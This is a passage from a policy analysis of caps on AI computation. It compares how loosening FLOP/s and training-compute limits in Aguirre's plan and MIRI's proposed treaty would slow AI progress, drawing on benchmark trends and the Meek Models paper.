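The cap on total computation restricts long autonomous projects because it covers every computation that could have affected an output, back to a person's last significant change. A system that runs at 10²⁰ FLOP/s and keeps building on its own results would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days, even before counting its training. But as efficiency improved, each year's systems would get more done in those 116 days than the previous year's.

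### More capable systems within the same cap

A developer could also keep the number of copies fixed and make each one more capable. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores rise when the cost of running a test is held fixed. A fixed budget buys more computation each year as chips get cheaper, so their results must be adjusted before they apply to a FLOP/s cap.

Their regressions make a rough adjustment possible, because they also estimate how much scores rise with each tenfold increase in spending. The table subtracts the part that cheaper chips would explain at 1.43× a year, the hardware rate that Gundlach and colleagues use. Gains are in the logit of the score:

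| Test | Yearly gain at fixed cost | Gain per tenfold increase in spending | Yearly gain at fixed computation | Score one year after 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 64% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 69% |
| AIME | 2.20 | 1.50 | 1.97 | 88% |

If these trends continued, the best GPQA Diamond score achievable with a fixed amount of computation would rise from 50% to about 85% in three years. The adjustment does not account for shrinking margins, so the true gains may be smaller. The SWE-bench Verified estimate rests on only 13 observations.

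Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the best score achieved under various price ceilings. On GPQA Diamond, progress under the ceilings had leveled off by the end of their data in November 2025. On the other two tests, scores rose at similar rates whatever the budget. A FLOP/s cap might therefore slow progress on some abilities considerably and hardly affect others.

A theoretical model gives a longer view. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare leading developers with "meek" ones, whose budgets are small and fixed. They assume that pretraining loss depends on training computation C as follows:

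loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Loss cannot fall below 1.7, however much computation is used. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7, so each gain is smaller than the last. The leaders raise their spending 3.6× a year, while everyone benefits from hardware that improves 1.4× a year and training methods that improve 2.8× a year. The leaders' advantage in loss grows for about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though their lead in computation keeps growing.

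A developer under a fixed cap on total training computation is in a similar position but doesn't benefit from cheaper chips. With that change, the largest gap between a capped developer and an uncapped one is about 3.8 years under the model's formula. By this measure, a cap would restrain progress most in its first few years.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson find that users with a fixed budget catch up with the leaders much faster if they only run models. They assume that a fixed budget per token can run a model with nine times as many effective parameters each year, based on Epoch AI's slowest price decline. The training computation that suits a model grows with the square of its size, so a model nine times as large corresponds to 81 times as much training computation. Better training methods raise this to 227 times as much effective computation. The leaders' effective computation grows only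 14× a year, so the user can soon afford to run the best model.

A FLOP/s cap weakens this effect, because only savings in computation count. At a loosening rate of 3×, the same calculation gives 3² × 2.8, or 25× a year, still faster than the leaders' 14×. At 1.7× it gives only 8×, so the capped system falls further behind in effective computation. The result at 3× is fragile because Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge that their calculation counts some progress in training methods twice, and without the factor of 2.8 the rate is 9×, slower than the leaders'.

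The 10²⁷ limit in Aguirre's plan also restricts how much training a larger model could get. Aguirre counts that model's training toward the total for any model distilled from it, so a developer couldn't evade the limit by distilling a system that exceeds it.

*Meek Models* leaves open whether its model applies to AI trained by reinforcement learning or on self-generated data, because such systems can learn skills that human text doesn't contain. A small difference in loss may also matter a lot when two systems compete directly. The paper predicts a "governance window" in which only a few organizations have the most capable AI and regulators can concentrate on them. It argues that once this window closes, limits on total computation may not be enough, and governments may need to regulate data, algorithms or research.

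### Restricting research as well as computation

MIRI's proposed treaty takes that approach (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every mental task. Inspectors would check that monitored training runs use only approved methods, such as those on a list of algorithms that existed before the agreement.

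MIRI wants to stop algorithms from improving, whereas Aguirre's agency would lower the limit as they improve. If that worked, the limits could stay fixed. But governments would have to police ideas, which are much harder to track than chips. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect violations.

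MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the limits are so low. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars and uses a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek's R1. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs, so MIRI prefers a wide safety margin. It also assumes that the agreement would take one or two years to come into force, and that the training computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be equivalent to a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, more than twice the computation used to train R1. MIRI notes that recent progress appears much faster. At Scher's median estimate of 16× a year, the equivalent would be about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

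MIRI admits that the thresholds are a gamble. The agreement would permit up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and those would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If secret research continued to cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, reaching the same capability on those chips would take 243 days after one year of research and 81 days after two. Negotiators could change the thresholds, as in Aguirre's plan.

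MIRI's agreement limits training but doesn't cap the speed at which AI systems run. People could keep using models trained before it came into force, including those above the training limit. If running those models later took less compute, the same chips could run more copies. The training limits therefore don't replace a FLOP/s cap for anyone worried about the number or speed of AI systems.

### How much time a loosening cap buys

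Aguirre expects the caps to become harder to maintain but argues that his plan would still give governments "valuable time and crucial control". The amount of time depends on what would happen without a cap. The largest AI systems would then gain from more chips as well as from efficiency, and an unchanged cap removes only the gain from chips.

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when one system can do a hundred times as much work as the cap initially permits. Suppose also that the largest system starts at the cap and, if the law allowed it, would grow 2.6× a year in computing speed, in line with the world's computing capacity. Counting executed operations, it would reach the dangerous level after these times:

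| Loosening rate | Without a cap | With an unchanged cap | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 37 months | 104 months | 67 months |
| 3× | 27 months | 50 months | 23 months |
| 10× | 17 months | 24 months | 7 months |

An unchanged cap delays progress by years if computational efficiency improves slowly, but only by months if it improves quickly. The delay is longer if the largest systems already exceed the cap, because they would have to shrink. If the cap loosens by 3× per year, forcing a developer down to it from ten times the cap would undo 2.1 years of progress.

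Legislation may take longer than that. Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Over that period, an unchanged cap would permit about 6 times as much work if the rate is 1.7× a year, 47 times as much at 3× and 3,200 times as much at 10×. A fixed cap could protect the public while lawmakers prepare similar legislation only if the rate is near the low end of this range.

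A temporary cap also creates a risk if it fails, because companies could keep buying chips and improving their models while it was in force. If efficiency tripled each year for three years, someone who then broke the rules could combine 27 times the efficiency with about 18 times the computing speed, and the most powerful system could suddenly do about 475 times as much work. MIRI's proposal reduces this risk by restricting research and keeping chips under supervision.

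Lowering the cap each year would prevent the gradual loosening only for a while. As a capped system gets smaller and individual chips get faster, the limit eventually has to apply to a single chip. If chip speeds keep rising 36% a year, this happens after about 11 years if the cap loosens 1.7× a year, six and a half years at 3× and three and a half years at 10×. Aguirre expects that governments might then have to regulate AI by its risks or capabilities instead.
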